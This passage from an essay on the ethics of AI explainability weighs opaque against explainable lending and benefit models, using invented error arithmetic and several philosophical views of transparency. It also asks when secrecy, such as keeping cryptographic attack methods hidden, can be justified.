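According to Buijsman, four studies published between 2020 and 2022 by Bell, Dziugaite, Nesvijevskaia, Wanner and their colleagues found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability. These results are compatible with Babic and Cohen's claim, because a cost that arises only in some cases need not show up as a general pattern. But they do mean that a lender cannot defend an opaque model just by saying that accuracy requires it. The lender should also build a readable model and compare the two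 on the same applications.

### An invented example

Suppose a lender makes this comparison and finds that the opaque model is more accurate. In this invented example, the opaque model misjudges 800 of 10,000 applicants. People who don't know why the lender refused them rarely spot a mistake, so the lender corrects only 5 per cent of the errors, which leaves 760. The explainable model misjudges 900. If explanations help people get 30 per cent of those errors corrected, 630 remain, and the less accurate model leads to fewer wrong decisions. If the lender corrects only 10 per cent, 810 remain, and the opaque model does better.

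The two models do equally well when the explainable one also leaves 760 errors. If *r* is the share of its errors that the lender repairs, then

900 × (1 − *r*) = 760

so *r* is 140/900, or about 15.6 per cent. An instrumentalist who cares only about the number of wrong decisions should choose the explainable model if the repair rate will be higher than this, and the opaque one if it will be lower.

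A rate of 15.6 per cent may be harder to reach than it sounds, because the errors include loans to people who could not repay them, and those people do not appeal. If half of the 900 errors are wrongful refusals, and the lender repairs only these, it has to repair 140 out of 450, or about 31 per cent. Many of the people wrongly refused would also be unable to tell from an explanation that the model had made a mistake.

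Now suppose that the repair rate is 10 per cent, and that someone thinks a true explanation is worth something for its own sake. Each model refuses 3,000 people. If the lender chooses the explainable model, all of them get a reason, but 50 more decisions are wrong. That is one more wrong decision for every sixty people given a reason. The explainable model is therefore better if giving sixty people a true reason is worth more than sparing one person a wrong decision, not counting any repairs the reasons lead to.

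For a small loan, I suspect many people would choose the sixty reasons.

Fewer would for a decision about prison, although a reason matters more there too. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment valued the offer of an explanation about as much as a nine-point cut in wrongful rejections, and here the loss is only half a percentage point of all applicants. But some probably wanted explanations for practical purposes, including getting mistakes repaired, and the example already includes those repairs.

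Some people who value explanations will reject this arithmetic because they think that minor complaints, however many there are, never add up to a serious one. Each of the 3,000 has only a minor complaint about going without a reason, while someone wrongly refused may have a serious one. Others will object to counting false explanations. A lender that kept the opaque model and sent out plausible guesses about the model's reasons would keep the accuracy, but false guesses would add nothing to the value of its letters.

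### A condition instead of a sum

Suppose the same two models decide who receives a state benefit. If the agency cannot show that the opaque model applies the rule the legislature passed, the model fails Lazar's condition of publicity, even if it makes 300 errors instead of 800. The lower figure would help only if outsiders could check it and see who decided what counted as an error.

The condition can also be weaker than someone who values individual explanations would want. If the agency can show the public its rule, its data, its test results and the authority under which it acts, the opaque model may pass, even though the agency refuses 3,000 people without giving them individual reasons. Lazar could then choose between the models by how many errors they make. But an explainable model could fail if it gave every claimant a true reason while applying a rule that an official had made up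 without authority, and nobody outside the agency could discover this.

Looking open is not enough to meet Lazar's condition. Ofri reports the legal scholar Ida Koivisto's finding that people take an organisation's willingness to be open as a sign of integrity, although an organisation that chooses what to reveal naturally chooses what makes it look good. Audits and investigations reveal more of the truth but make the organisation seem less legitimate. Koivisto is describing whether people regard an organisation as legitimate, whereas Lazar's condition concerns whether they are in a position to know. An audit can therefore help to meet the condition even if it makes the organisation look bad.

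People who think of transparency as a condition of legitimate power can still take its costs into account. Vredenburgh, for example, recognises a right to explanation only where the burden is tolerable. But people who hold this view use costs to decide what the condition requires, or whether an emergency excuses a breach of it, rather than weighing each explanation as a small benefit against a number of errors.

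### When secrecy is the right choice

All three views allow that secrecy is sometimes right, as it probably is for the methods of attacking encryption. They disagree about what follows.

For an instrumentalist, the only loss from secrecy is the benefits that openness would have brought, such as a chance for outside cryptographers to check the findings. If secrecy prevents more harm than those benefits are worth, the companies have nothing further to regret and owe nobody compensation. They should publish their methods later if that would be useful, and otherwise they can keep them secret.

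Those who think people are owed reasons will say that a duty can be outweighed without disappearing. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to drive a neighbour to hospital does the right thing but still owes the friend an explanation. Likewise, a lender that is right to use the opaque model still owes the people it refuses an admission that it cannot give its reasons, and it should keep looking for a way to provide them. Buijsman similarly holds that a lack of explainability may not be an immediate reason to reject a system but is a strong reason to look for another arrangement.

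If transparency is a condition of legitimate power, those who act in secret must justify their power in some other way, and good results are not enough. Heald discusses Simone Chambers's examples of decisions that people may make better in private, including those in peace negotiations. Negotiators who speak in public try to please their supporters and then find it hard to compromise. But an agreement they reach in private needs some kind of public ratification to be legitimate.

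Bruno argues that the ideals behind democratic openness, which he says are representation, liberty and equality, also permit concealment in some settings, such as deliberation and dissent. He also proposes adversarial practices through which people can challenge unjustified secrecy, but they can do this only if they know that a secret exists. The joint statement on cryptography disclosed that there was one, but the companies did not announce any independent review of what they and the government had decided to withhold. Elected representatives, advised by cryptographers whom neither the companies nor the NSA had chosen, could examine the findings in private and report on whether the secrecy was necessary and when it should end.

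Suppose some years from now everyone has replaced the weak cryptography, nobody can exploit the old methods, and researchers have nothing left to learn from them. An instrumentalist would have no reason to open the files. Someone who thinks the companies owed an explanation to the people who relied on that cryptography would say the companies still owe it and can now give it safely. Lazar would want the public or its representatives to see the dates and the record of who decided what, because citizens could not otherwise tell whether the companies and officials had used their power properly.
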